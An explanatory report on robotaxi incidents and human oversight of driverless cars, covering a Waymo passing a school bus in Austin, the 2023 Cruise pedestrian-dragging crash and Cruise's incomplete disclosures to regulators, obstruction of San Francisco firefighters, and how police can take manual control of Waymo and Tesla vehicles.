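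The ADS may not have had such a reading. It almost certainly detected the bus, because it stopped and asked about it, but it may not have made out the signals. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* describes videos of cars that did not stop at all, which could point to a perception problem. In a statement that Koopman quotes, Waymo told an Austin television station that it had worked with the district to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions". Its engineers evidently thought their software could get better at recognising the signals. None of this establishes what the software detected on 12 January.

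Alternatively, the ADS may have detected the signals and let the agent's answer override them. The car's question to the agent doesn't show which happened, because Waymo's cars sometimes send questions only as a precaution. If the sensors had detected flashing lights and two stop arms, a single "No" should have triggered a second check instead of releasing the car.

The wording of the question may also have misled the agent. It combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so a "No" could mean that the agent saw some other kind of bus or a school bus with its lights off. The prompt did not mention the stop arms, and the NTSB did not report whether the agent could answer "not sure". The agent may also have been careless. Interiano wrote that Aurora investigates how such errors occur and may change its tools or processes as a result. This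 is sensible because a wrong answer alone does not show whether the agent was careless or the screen was confusing.

The public evidence rules out a lost connection or a failure to detect the bus. The fault described in the recall also doesn't fit well, because it made cars drive on by their own calculation, whereas this one waited for an answer. Waymo had also installed the fix in all affected cars two months earlier. The incident may expose a gap in that fix. The fix makes the ADS stay stopped for a school bus with its signals on, so it might not help once an agent has told the ADS that there isn't one.

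The evidence cannot show whether the main failure was in perception, the weight given to the agent's answer, or the question the ADS asked, and all three may have contributed. Waymo's logs could settle much of this by showing how likely the ADS rated active signals to be before it asked. If it rated them as unlikely, perception was at fault. If it rated them as likely and the car still moved, the ADS gave the answer too much weight. A recording of the agent's screen would help investigators judge the question.

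NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo for this kind of material, including video of any remote assistance and an explanation of the ADS's decisions. However, it covers incidents only up to 3 December 2025, the day NHTSA sent it. The public may not see Waymo's answers in any case. In a related inquiry into a Waymo that struck a child in Santa Monica, the published copy of Waymo's reply contains NHTSA's questions but none of the answers.

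### Better questions, second readers and fixed rules

Rewording the question would be the easiest change. Waymo could ask separately whether the vehicle is a school bus, whether red lights are flashing and whether a stop arm is out. It could also let the agent answer "cannot tell", and keep the car stopped unless the answers clearly rule out a loading bus. If each of the two extra questions takes three seconds, the agent would need six more seconds to respond. This would delay the car only when it doesn't have to wait for the bus anyway, such as when the bus is parked with its lights off. However, an agent who answers the same checklist many times a day may start clicking through it by habit.

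Waymo could require a second agent to confirm any answer that lets a car pass a possible school bus, but this would take more staff time. If one request in 50 needed a second agent, who took as long as the first, the total workload would rise by 2%, equal to at most 1.4 of the roughly 70 agents on duty. The car would wait a few more seconds if the agents answered in turn, and longer if no second agent was free.

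If each agent answered wrongly one time in 100, and their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong one time in 10,000. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because two people looking at the same poor picture and the same confusing question tend to make the same mistake. The second agent should at least answer without seeing the first agent's reply.

The strictest option is a rule that no remote answer can waive. Koopman suggested that Waymo might treat every stopped school bus as loading, whatever its lights show. Such a rule needs no extra agents for each request, and on 12 January it would have kept the car in place as long as the ADS still classified the vehicle as a school bus. However, a car could wait indefinitely for a bus that had broken down or parked for the day, blocking the traffic behind it until the car found another route or a roadside crew arrived. A looser version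 would keep the car stopped only while its own sensors detected active signals. This would avoid most of those delays but fail whenever the sensors missed the signals.

Such a rule would make the car less responsive to its remote agents, and so perhaps less corrigible, but it would only ever keep the car stopped. It would not interfere with anyone trying to halt the car, and Waymo could still change the rule through a software update.

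All of these options still depend on someone or something recognising a school bus from the car's cameras. Koopman pointed out that Austin's district has had a bus-tracking app since 2016 and that school districts publish their stops and times. If Waymo could use that information, an agent's "No" could trigger a second look when the car is at a scheduled stop at 7:55 on a school morning. Checking the schedule would take almost no staff time, and a bad camera angle would not affect it.

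## San Francisco, October 2023: a Cruise car pulled over before anyone could stop it

On 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath before a human could respond. The car in Austin had waited for a human's answer, but the answer was wrong.

Cruise (2024) published two outside reports on the crash in a single filing. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company told the authorities, and the engineering firm Exponent examined what the car did. Koopman combined the timings from both reports into one sequence.

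At about 9:29 p.m. the empty Cruise car was waiting at a red light at Fifth and Market Streets, next to a Nissan with a human driver. The light turned green and both cars set off. On the far side of the intersection, a woman began to cross against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She got across the Cruise car's lane but stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled.

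It is debatable whether the Cruise car could have avoided hitting her, but its next movement is harder to defend. The car began braking 0.25 seconds before impact. Exponent calculated that it would have stopped in time if it had begun 0.78 seconds before impact, when she landed in its lane. Exponent thought that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman objected that the car had already tracked her moving into the Nissan's path and should have treated this as a warning.

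### The first nine seconds

| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Cruise car hits the woman at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts moving again |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's movement |
| Within 5 | Remote assistance staff in Arizona connect to the car's video and sound |
| 5.8 | The car detects a mismatch between its wheel speeds and begins to stop |
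| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

After the first stop, the car dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped again with a rear tyre on at least one of her legs. The car might have dragged her much further, since Cruise's software allowed it to travel up to 100 feet, or a full block, to find a safe place to stop.

### Why the car moved

The car pulled over to reach a minimal risk condition, or stable stop. Cruise's software selected the type of stop partly by estimating where the car had been hit. A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop in this case, but the software classified the collision as a side impact, which it treated as less severe. It therefore triggered an "outermost lane stop", in which the car pulls over out of traffic.

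The software located an impact using the objects the car had been tracking just before contact. The woman was on the ground close to the front bumper, where the car's body hid most of her from its lidar (laser sensors that measure distance). The lidar could detect only one raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the tracking data placed her beside the car instead of in front of it.

Even an outermost lane stop should not have required the car to move, because it was already in the outermost lane. But Cruise's map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the ADS calculated that it still had to pull over. Exponent named the side-impact error as the root cause of the movement and the map error as a contributing factor.

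The car had also lost track of the woman as a pedestrian, but Exponent concluded that this did not affect what it did after the collision. Cruise's collision software treated anything that was not a vehicle as a possible "vulnerable road user", meaning a person outside a vehicle. So the car pulled over even though its software treated what it had hit as possibly a person. Koopman thought this was a poor approach to safety.

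Exponent found no broken hardware and no software fault that could have contributed. A camera on the car's left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time, so the information needed to prevent the dragging was available. The ADS briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them.

The car stopped because the woman's legs kept its left rear wheel from turning in step with the others, and the mismatch built up until a system that monitors the car for malfunctions ordered a stop. Exponent calls this stop "immediate", but Koopman points out that the car slowed gradually. It took three seconds to stop from 7.7 mph, and could have stopped in less than one second if it had braked as hard as it did after the impact. The monitor was not checking for people, so if the woman's body had interfered less with the wheels, the car might have kept going.

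### Too fast for a human

The car stood still for about 0.05 seconds. The round trip between a Waymo car and an American agent takes about six times as long, not counting the agent's thinking time.

Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds, and Koopman lists this among the things that went right. But by then the car had been moving for up to three seconds. Exponent estimates that drivers take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. A remote worker who connected at five seconds and reacted that quickly would have sent a stop command at seven or eight seconds, when the car was already slowing down.

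The worker would also have needed to understand what had happened. The car automatically sent a three-second clip that showed only the collision. A 14-second clip followed about three minutes later, but that did not show the dragging either. The live feed was more useful. According to a Cruise employee's interview notes, one remote worker saw the woman land on the bonnet and could "see and hear the bumps", and another saw that the car was already pulling over.

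Koopman argues that a safety driver in the car could have prevented the dragging. This is plausible even though the car paused only briefly, because a driver who had braked hard for the impact would probably have kept a foot on the brake.

A bystander called 911 about two minutes after the crash. There is no sign that Cruise or its contractors ever called, although the remote staff knew that someone was hurt. Emergency crews arrived about six minutes after the bystander's call and spoke to the remote staff through the car. The crews told the staff several times to keep the car parked and disable it, and it stayed where it was while firefighters lifted it off the woman. Relaying instructions through the car worked well, but only because the car had already stopped.

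### Should a car wait for permission to move?

Koopman recommends that a robotaxi wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision, even if it is blocking traffic. He thinks the Cruise car should have needed approval from remote staff before it moved, because it had recently lost track of a pedestrian who had probably been hit. He argues that, at the very least, a car should not move until it is clear where every vulnerable person nearby is, including anyone who might be underneath it.

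Cruise's car moved unless something stopped it, so the harm was done by the time a person understood the scene. Under the proposal, the car would have to wait for approval before moving, so a slow answer would only make the wait longer.

Waiting also protects against more kinds of error than Cruise's remedy. In its recall report, Cruise described a software update that would have kept the car stationary in the October crash. The update corrects that mistake, but the software might misjudge the next collision in some other way, whereas a car that always waits only needs to detect that it has hit something.

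The main objection is that a stopped car can be dangerous. Another driver might run into it, especially on a fast road or in the dark, and it might block an ambulance. Koopman accepts that it is good to move a car out of traffic quickly. He suspects that Cruise's engineers were under pressure to make the cars do so, because the company had faced heavy criticism for cars that stalled and blocked streets.

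This objection is weak at Fifth and Market. The speed limit was 25 mph and the car was already in the outermost lane, so waiting 30 seconds would have added little risk. Pulling over at once may well be safer than waiting after a minor collision between two vehicles on a freeway.

A rule could account for this difference. After hitting anything other than a vehicle, the car would stay still until a person had checked around and beneath it, but it could pull over without waiting after hitting a vehicle on a fast road. Cruise's software already distinguished vehicles from other objects, so this would not need a new kind of sensor. However, the rule could fail if the car hit a motorcycle and the rider ended up underneath.

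The rule would also depend on the remote staff, who might not answer or might give the wrong answer, as the agent in Austin did. The car could move by itself after a time limit, but that would bring back the original danger if someone were trapped. It would be safer to pass an unanswered request to another centre and keep the car where it is, unless staying put is clearly more dangerous.

### Santa Monica: a Waymo that stayed where it was

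A Waymo car did wait after it hit a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the girl got out of a car near her school at about 8:30 a.m. and hurried into the road between two stopped vehicles. The empty Waymo, travelling at 17 mph, braked but still hit her, then stopped in its lane almost immediately.

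The girl fell, then got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A remote assistance agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb further up the street, where it stayed until the police arrived. In San Francisco, by contrast, the car pulled over by itself and a bystander made the emergency call.

The Santa Monica car stopped in its lane and moved to the kerb only after an agent gave it directions. That is hard to reconcile with Waymo's letter to Markey, sent less than four weeks later, which describes cars that pull over after a collision whether or not an operator confirms it.

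The ADS may have kept the car still because it detected the girl nearby or could not find a clear path to the kerb. The letter may also have left out that the system was designed to respond differently to collisions with pedestrians. The NTSB has not published how long the car waited or why.

It matters which explanation is right, because Waymo's collision alerts, however fast, give the operator no control if the car pulls over without waiting for a reply. Such a car would be safe only if its software first checked that nobody was underneath, and the letter doesn't describe such a check.

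The Santa Monica collision is only weak evidence that waiting is the better policy. The wait seems to have done little harm, as the NTSB mentions no second collision. But the girl had walked away, so pulling over at once might have been harmless too. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened a federal investigation five days after the collision, lists Waymo's "post-impact response" among the subjects. The investigation could show whether the car was following a rule or had failed to pull over.

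### What Cruise told its overseers

Regulators can correct a fleet only if they know what its cars have done. Cruise's remote staff and a contractor at the scene knew about the dragging on the night of the crash. The contractor found blood and pieces of skin two to three car lengths from where the car had stopped, and took more than 100 photos and videos. But this information was slow to reach Cruise's leaders, and the company apparently did not interview the remote staff until 10 October.

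At 3:45 a.m. on 3 October, Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, told colleagues that the car had moved after the impact, apparently with the woman beneath it. He inferred this from data held by the remote assistance centre. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials later that day. In notes from a meeting to prepare for the NHTSA briefing, a Cruise lawyer called the car's movement the "biggest issue candidly".

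Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging to the mayor's office, NHTSA or California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). They planned to let a 45-second video that showed it "speak for itself" and then answer questions. Wood's home internet connection was poor, so the video froze or went blank, and nobody told the officials what they had missed. That afternoon, the video played properly for San Francisco's transport agency, police and fire department. Those officials noticed the car move a second time and asked about it.

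Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written report to NHTSA, which requires companies to describe what happened after a crash as well as during it. In its second report, a week later, Cruise said there were no updates. It had given a paralegal most of the responsibility for these reports. Cruise added that the car had pulled the woman forward only in its third report, in early November, after General Motors urged it to.

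The DMV made a more serious allegation. In its order suspending Cruise's permits, it said that the video it saw on 3 October ended when the car first stopped, that Cruise did not disclose any further movement, and that the DMV learned of the movement from another government agency. Quinn Emanuel found it more likely that Cruise had played the full video, or tried to, but that the DMV could not see all of it. However, one Cruise employee who attended the meeting remembered it as the DMV did, and a forensic examination of Wood's computer did not settle the matter.

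This dispute matters less because Quinn Emanuel agreed that nobody from Cruise told the DMV about the dragging, and found that Cruise should have done so whichever video it played.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad coordination, an "us versus them" attitude and a preoccupation with correcting news stories that held the Cruise car responsible for the whole accident. It did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive its regulators. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video on the afternoon of 3 October and discussed the dragging with city officials, which would be odd if it were trying to hide it. But two people gave Quinn Emanuel second-hand accounts of an employee's relief that the DMV had not noticed, and one recalled the phrase "we dodged a bullet".

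The finding on intent warrants caution because Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and General Motors and did not interview any regulators. Koopman advises assuming that both outside reports put Cruise in the best possible light. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the law firm wrote almost nothing about General Motors' role, and that heavy redactions in Exponent's analysis hide even the number of cameras on the car.

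Smith considers Cruise's treatment of the press the worst part of its conduct, and argues that at some point the company began to mislead the public intentionally. The evidence for this is strong. After learning that the car had dragged the woman, Cruise's leaders discussed whether to correct their public statement and decided not to. For hours afterwards, the communications team kept telling reporters that the car had come to "a complete stop immediately" after hitting her.

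### From one car to the whole fleet

On 3 October, the day after the crash, Cruise's engineering and safety teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided the data did not justify doing so. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare event.

The DMV also had the power to stop the cars but did not yet have the facts. It asked for the full video on 10 October, received it on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. Until then, Cruise's driverless cars stayed in service without the fix. If the DMV had received the full video on 3 October and taken the same 11 days to act, it would have suspended the permits by 14 October.

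The DMV said it issued the suspension order because Cruise's vehicles might not respond safely in incidents involving pedestrians, and because Cruise's omission had made it harder to judge whether the vehicles were safe. The order took effect immediately, although Cruise could still test its cars in California with safety drivers.

Within days, Cruise paused driverless operations in every city where it ran them. In early November it recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles. Vogt and several other leaders left the company, and in December Cruise cut 24% of its workforce. In January 2024 Cruise accepted Quinn Emanuel's conclusions and acknowledged that state regulators, NHTSA, the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were looking into its conduct.

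Cruise offered the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, $75,000 to settle claims that the company had withheld information. In June 2024, the commission approved a settlement of $112,500. That September, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete crash reports.

In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a further $500,000. The admission undercuts Quinn Emanuel's more charitable view of the company's dealings with NHTSA, but it does not settle which video the DMV saw.

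The three penalties total about $2.1 million, which is small compared with the loss of the business. Cruise never resumed driverless passenger service. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The crash was not the main reason GM gave, but it had kept Cruise's driverless cars off the road for more than a year while competitors expanded.

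## San Francisco, 2022 to 2023: driverless cars at fires and other emergency scenes

For months before the October 2023 crash, San Francisco's firefighters and police struggled to get some driverless cars to stop and others to move out of the way. They had legal authority over traffic at an emergency, but no direct way to give a driverless car an order.

City officials took the problem to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) on 7 August 2023, three days before it was due to vote on expanding Cruise's and Waymo's services. In their slides for the hearing, *CPUC Status Conference* (Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues, 2023), they counted about 50 written fire department reports of interference that year. Fire chief Jeanine Nicholson raised the figure to 55 because five more incidents had happened over the weekend (CPUC, *Reporters' Transcript*, 2023).

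### What the reports can and cannot show

The city sorted the reports into "stops" and "driving". The "stops" reports involved cars that blocked the way to an emergency or the entrance of a fire station. The "driving" reports involved cars that drove into a scene, behaved unpredictably near it, or hit or nearly hit firefighters or their equipment. An emergency stop button could stop a car rolling towards a hose, but it would not move one parked across a station's driveway.

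Firefighters wrote the reports, at first under the department's general heading "Unusual Occurrence". In June 2023 the department renamed them "Autonomous Vehicle Incident" reports, according to Mission Local (2023), a San Francisco news site that published all 55. Most date from May onwards. The companies were expanding at the time, but the new heading may also have prompted firefighters to report incidents they would not have reported before.

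The reports alone do not give a rate per mile, and they omit incidents that nobody wrote up. The city also presented no comparable count for human drivers. At the hearing, the head of a San Francisco organisation for blind people pointed out that human drivers block fire engines too.

Mileage figures allow a rough comparison with human drivers. Cruise said its driverless cars had covered almost 2.1 million miles in the city by mid-July, about ten times as many as all other companies combined. SFCTA, the county's transport agency, reports in *Transportation Authority holds autonomous vehicle hearing* that autonomous cars drove 7 million miles in San Francisco in 2022, or about 0.2% of all driving there. That implies about 3.5 billion miles of driving a year, so driverless cars accounted for roughly one mile in 800 in early 2023. At the same rate of reported interference per mile, human drivers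 would have caused about 200 such incidents a day, in a city whose fire department answers about 440 calls a day.

That seems unlikely, so driverless cars were probably worse per mile. But the estimate is crude. Most of the incidents happened in or near the Tenderloin, the city's busiest district for emergency calls, and firefighters may have reported robotaxis for things they would have overlooked in a human driver.

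### A broken window, fallen wires and a traffic cone

On 22 January 2023, a Cruise car drove towards firefighters and their hoses at a fire on Hayes Street. One firefighter "yelled at it twice to stop", banged a fist on the hood, then smashed a window, and the car stopped. It is unclear whether the car reacted to the damage or a remote worker stopped it. Two days later, another Cruise car approached an outdoor fire nearby and stopped on top of a hose, between the firefighters and their engine. The firefighters could not move the car themselves. After several minutes they reached an operator through its intercom, and it took several more minutes to move the car.

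Police officers had similar trouble. On 9 February, an officer shouted "No! You stay!" at a Waymo that nearly rolled over a hose at a fatal explosion and fire. KALW (2023) broadcast a police recording, possibly from the same incident, in which an officer describes a Waymo "inching" towards a main water line. The police managed to put that car in park and waited for Waymo to collect it.

On 21 March, a windstorm brought down a record number of trees and some of the overhead wires that power the city's buses. Two Cruise cars drove through caution tape strung across a street and caught a fallen wire on their rooftop equipment. They kept going uphill until the tension in the wire stopped them. The wire was dead, but a live one could have endangered anyone nearby. Apart from the tape, there was no attempt to intervene.

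On 28 July, firefighters put a traffic cone on the bonnet of a Cruise car to keep it still after it came dangerously close to a fire truck outside a station. A Cruise representative asked them to remove the cone so that the company could move the car remotely, but the firefighter in charge refused until someone arrived in person. Using a cone was more practical than the official procedure because it required no telephone or training, but anyone else could use one to strand a car.

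Genevieve Shiroma, the commissioner who presided over the hearing, said that none of the reported incidents had caused injuries. But in May, a Cruise car ran over several lengths of hose and did several thousand dollars' worth of damage. In June, a firefighter guiding a reversing engine had to jump clear of another Cruise car, and without that guidance the engine hit a parked car.

### The disputed ambulance delay

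The most serious allegation concerned a pedestrian's death. On 14 August, a week after the hearing, two Cruise cars stopped in the right two lanes of a four-lane, one-way street where a vehicle had hit the pedestrian. According to the fire department's report, someone had to move a police car from another lane before the ambulance could leave. AI Incident Database's *Driverless Taxis Blocked Ambulance in Fatal Accident, San Francisco Fire Dept. Says* (2023) reproduces a New York Times article on the report. The pedestrian died in hospital, and the department said the delay contributed to the "poor outcome", according to KTVU's *San Francisco Fire Department says Cruise cars hindered life-saving efforts*.

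Cruise denied that its cars had delayed the ambulance, saying that the first had left promptly and that there was room to pass the second. The AI Incident Database now describes later reports as having cleared Cruise of fault, and lists one that found that a city bus had hit the man. That finding does not establish whether the Cruise cars delayed the ambulance. Even if they did, he was already critically injured, and a faster departure might not have saved him. The case is therefore weak evidence that a blocked road caused a death, though it does not make the other reports less credible.

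### Why shouting and hand signals failed

A human driver usually understands and obeys a police officer's raised hand within a second or two. A driverless car's ADS must first detect the officer, recognise the gesture and work out what the officer wants. Similarly, tape and cones stop a driverless car only if its software recognises them and treats the road beyond as closed. Waymo said its cars could recognise gestures, tape, cones and wires, but the reports show that recognition was unreliable.

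If the ADS cannot interpret an officer's directions, the officer has to reach someone at the company. The city's slides showed a chain of contacts that could include a 911 dispatcher, customer service, a remote adviser and a field crew. Darius Luttropp, a deputy fire chief, told the hearing that firefighters generally do not carry phones, because their work would expose the phones to water and other hazards. Traffic officers cannot safely leave a junction to talk to a remote adviser about one car.

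Reaching a company attendant did not always get the car moved. On 9 May, a Waymo blocked a fire truck that was backing into its station. The car's window lowered after a firefighter pounded on it, and the firefighter spoke to a Waymo attendant. The attendant said that neither of them could move the car, and the window then closed mid-conversation. The truck eventually drove round the block so that the car could leave.

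Emergency responders had authority at the scene but no account on the remote assistance system. A remote worker logs in, so the company knows who is sending the advice. A firefighter beside the car may have a better view and a stronger legal claim to be obeyed, but the car cannot easily distinguish a firefighter's shout from anyone else's.

The companies had some reason for caution, since a car that obeyed every shout, or let anyone who opened the door drive away, would be easy to abuse. Cruise said hostile acts by the public, such as slashing tyres or breaking windows, caused about 22% of the cases in which its crews had to retrieve a car. By August, both companies could let a first responder drive a car manually, as a police officer later did in Austin. At Cruise, remote staff had to verify the responder's identity, then unlock the doors and disengage the automated driving system. These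 steps protected against theft, but the responder still had to reach a remote worker before driving the car.

The right instruction also depends on which service is responding. Prashanthi Rao Raman, a Cruise vice president, said the company had learned that police tend to want a car to stop where it is, while firefighters sometimes want it to get out of the way. A general rule to stop near flashing lights would sometimes obstruct firefighters. The fire department preferred to keep the cars away from emergencies altogether by marking off areas they could not enter.

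### How long it took to move a car

Some of the fire department's reports give times, which are approximate.

| Date in 2023 | What the car obstructed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| 21 March | A fire engine on its way to an incident | About 1 minute |
| 5 June | An engine leaving its station for an urgent call | Over 2 minutes |
| 7 June | The same engine in its station | Over 8 minutes |
| 26 July | Space beside an engine at a fire | About 30 minutes |

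The companies' own averages cover a different set of events. Cruise reported 177 unexpected retrievals between 1 January and 18 July, averaging about 14 minutes each. Waymo reported 58 between January and June, averaging about 10 minutes each. Waymo counted only trips with public passengers.

Neither average measures how long firefighters waited. Julia Friedlander, a city transport official, said the companies had classed none of the incidents the city had recently discussed with them as a retrieval or a minimal risk condition. A car needs no retrieval if it blocks a fire engine for two minutes and then drives off, or if it runs over a hose without stopping.

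The companies' figures on emergency scenes have the same weakness, because a car can get through a scene without help and still get in the firefighters' way. Cruise said that its cars had encountered 168,000 such scenes and got through 98 to 99% of them without help. Remote staff would therefore have dealt with roughly 1,700 to 3,400, and Cruise said they resolved all but 17. Cruise acknowledged that it had not had time to verify all its data.

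Human intervention caused some of the stoppages. In about 17% of Cruise's retrievals, or around 30 cases, remote staff had been too cautious and told the car to reach a minimal risk condition too early. The city said both companies also blamed remote advisers' mistakes for some of the incidents it had reviewed with them. Better access to remote staff would not have been enough unless they knew when stopping would make matters worse.

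The fire department considered even the companies' average times far too slow. Nicholson told the commissioners that a fire can double in size in a minute, and Luttropp said that "immediate" did not mean 30 seconds or 14 minutes.

### The companies' replies and the vote

Both companies relied heavily on their safety records. Cruise said its cars had been in 54% fewer collisions than human drivers in comparable conditions. Waymo said its cars had no collisions with injuries in their first million driverless miles. These figures matter to the overall case for robotaxis, but they do not address the firefighters' complaint, because collision records do not include the harm caused when a blocked fire engine reaches a burning building late.

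The companies also pointed to training. Waymo had trained more than 900 San Francisco police officers and firefighters, while Cruise had not kept count of how many it trained. Luttropp estimated that about a third of the fire department's 1,800 staff had received some training, but said it did not address the problems crews were now having on the streets. The training mostly covered tasks such as cutting open a crashed electric car, because the department had initially expected driverless cars to get out of its way.

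Training also becomes harder as more companies arrive, because each has its own procedure. California had licensed 41 companies to test or operate autonomous vehicles. Nicole Jones, a police commander, said officers could not succeed with 41 protocols and telephone numbers.

Software changes were more promising because they could reduce the need for firefighters to intervene. Cruise said it had improved how its cars handled caution tape and hoses. Waymo had added spoken announcements of what a car was about to do, and codes on the car's sides that responders could scan to call the company. It could also alert its other cars to a closed road, sometimes within a minute. Luttropp welcomed the latest advances but noted that some were only a week or two old, and that the companies had made them after the hearing was announced.

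On 10 August the CPUC allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for rides and operate around the clock (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, *Bay Area lawmakers want Cruise and Waymo to turn over safety data*, 2023). Commissioner John Reynolds, who had been Cruise's managing counsel until 2021, did not plan to recuse himself, according to Mission Local's *SF cops, firefighters vent prior to big vote on driverless car expansion* (2023).

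Industry representatives had argued that the CPUC's job was to protect passengers and that the DMV should handle interference with first responders. A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, injuring the car's passenger. The DMV then had Cruise halve its active fleet (Hull, 2023, *San Francisco orders Cruise to cut robotaxi fleet by half*). Although the state could restrict a whole fleet within days, firefighters still had no quick way to stop an individual car.

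Police had little power to penalise traffic violations by driverless cars. A human driver who fails to yield to a fire engine faces a $490 fine and a point on their licence. But California law at the time required officers to hand a citation for a moving violation to the driver, so they could not issue one to a car without a driver. The state has since changed its rules on citations and emergency access.

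### Did such incidents become rarer?

Reported incidents fell after 2023, according to fire department data described in *Driverless car chaos in SF is on the decline*. The article attributed most of the fall to Cruise grounding its fleet after the October crash, so the fall is weak evidence that the remaining cars had become better at responding to firefighters.

Waymo's service then grew quickly. Monthly robotaxi trips in San Francisco rose from 3,576 in March 2022 to 400,731 in December 2024, according to SFCTA's *Resolution Approving the Conceptual Safety-Focused Autonomous Vehicle Permitting Framework* (2025). In a letter to the agency, Waymo (2024) said its cars successfully handled hundreds of interactions with emergency vehicles and scenes every day, but did not say how many they handled badly.

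By spring 2026, city officials were telling federal regulators that the problem had returned. *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse* quotes Patrick Rabbitt, the head of the fire department, as saying that Waymos were "frequently now blocking our fire stations". He said the department had not seen this behaviour "in a few years", which suggests that the problem had eased in the meantime. But this is testimony rather than a count, and with many more cars on the road, incidents could become more frequent even if each car caused fewer.

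The procedure at the scene had changed less than the size of the fleet. According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), firefighters still began with hand signals, then tried to speak to the company through the car, and might receive permission to drive it themselves if remote staff could not move it. Since January 2025, the CPUC has required companies to report more detail about stopped vehicles and the obstructions they cause. But the companies asked for confidentiality, and SFCTA found the first published reports so heavily redacted that the city still could not calculate a trend.

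## Austin, March 2026: a police officer takes the wheel

On 1 March 2026, a police officer in Austin got into a robotaxi that was blocking an ambulance and drove it out of the way. San Francisco's firefighters had struggled to do the same in 2023.

A gunman had killed three people and injured 15 in the West Sixth Street nightlife district. The first 911 call came at 1:58 a.m. About eight minutes later, a Waymo stopped in the middle of nearby Nueces Street in front of an ambulance, an emergency medical commander told a city hearing covered by The Austin Chronicle.

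The car was on its way to pick up a rider. Waymo said, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin 6th Street shooting*, that the car met a blocked road, began a U-turn and "briefly yielded" when another ambulance appeared partway through. Stopping is often the right way to yield, but this car was sideways across the street, so stopping put it in the ambulance's way. A human driver would probably have finished the turn first.

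Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* gives timings based on a bystander's video. The officer arrived about 30 seconds into the recording and scanned a code on the car's side with his phone, which connected him to Waymo. He got into the driver's seat about 30 seconds later. He then needed nearly another minute, while talking to Waymo's staff, to switch off automated driving and move the car into a parking garage. Waymo says the whole episode lasted under three minutes.

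The ambulance had taken another route, and officials said the delay had no significant effect on patients. Jay Blazek Crossley, who runs a Texas transport safety group, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the system for letting an officer move such a car "didn't exist four years ago".

A second blockage that night received less attention. Firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances, but four or five Waymos queued at Sixth and Guadalupe, and ambulances backed up behind them. Police officers and firefighters signalled by hand for several minutes, through several cycles of the traffic light, but the cars moved only after responders contacted Waymo's remote staff. As the Chronicle reports it, city officials' assurance about patient care covered only the first blockage, although the second seems to have lasted longer and held up more than one ambulance.

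### The takeover procedure

The officer in Austin followed steps that Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025) gives for the company's Jaguar cars.

| Step | What the responder does | Does it depend on Waymo? |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the car | Looks for the logo, roof sensors and licence plate | No |
| Contact the company | Scans the code, calls the hotline or presses a button on the steering wheel | Yes, and on a working phone or data connection |
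| Make sure it will not drive off | Opens a door and keeps it open | No |
| Unlock it | Asks staff to unlock it remotely, or breaks a window | Only for remote unlocking |
| Switch off automated driving | Identifies themselves and asks staff to authorise manual mode | Yes |
| Drive it away | Uses the ordinary controls | Not once staff have authorised manual mode |
| Tow it | Loads it onto a flatbed truck | No, but improvised methods will probably damage the sensors |

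A responder can therefore immobilise a Waymo without anyone's permission but needs Waymo's permission to drive it. The gear selector, parking brake and start button do not respond while the car is in autonomous mode. Being able to immobilise the car did not help on Nueces Street, where it had already stopped and needed to move.

The guide also covers cutting the cables of the car's 12-volt battery, which disables the electronics. A firefighter who does this to stop the car from moving also removes the power needed to shift it out of Park, which makes the car harder to clear from the road.

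Waymo may once have given responders more independence. According to 9to5Google (2019), responders following its guide for an earlier minivan could switch to manual mode by pressing a combination of buttons in the vehicle. In the current Jaguar, pressing the "disengage" buttons on the steering wheel only calls Waymo's staff.

Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026), which covers the Model Y, puts the steps in a different order. If a car is in the roadway, the responder should first ask a Tesla representative to move it remotely. If that fails, the responder can request access to the controls, but must be in uniform and ready to show a badge or official identification to a camera on the pillar between the doors. The plan lists a tow truck as the last resort.

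A responder who cannot reach Tesla can keep the car in place but cannot easily move it. Tesla advises "caging" the car by placing obstacles visible to its cameras in front of it, behind it and on both sides. Responders can also chock the wheels and open a cabin door, which makes the car park. But pushing a Model Y can overheat its motor unless the car is in Neutral or a special towing mode, and selecting either requires Tesla's help or access to the controls.

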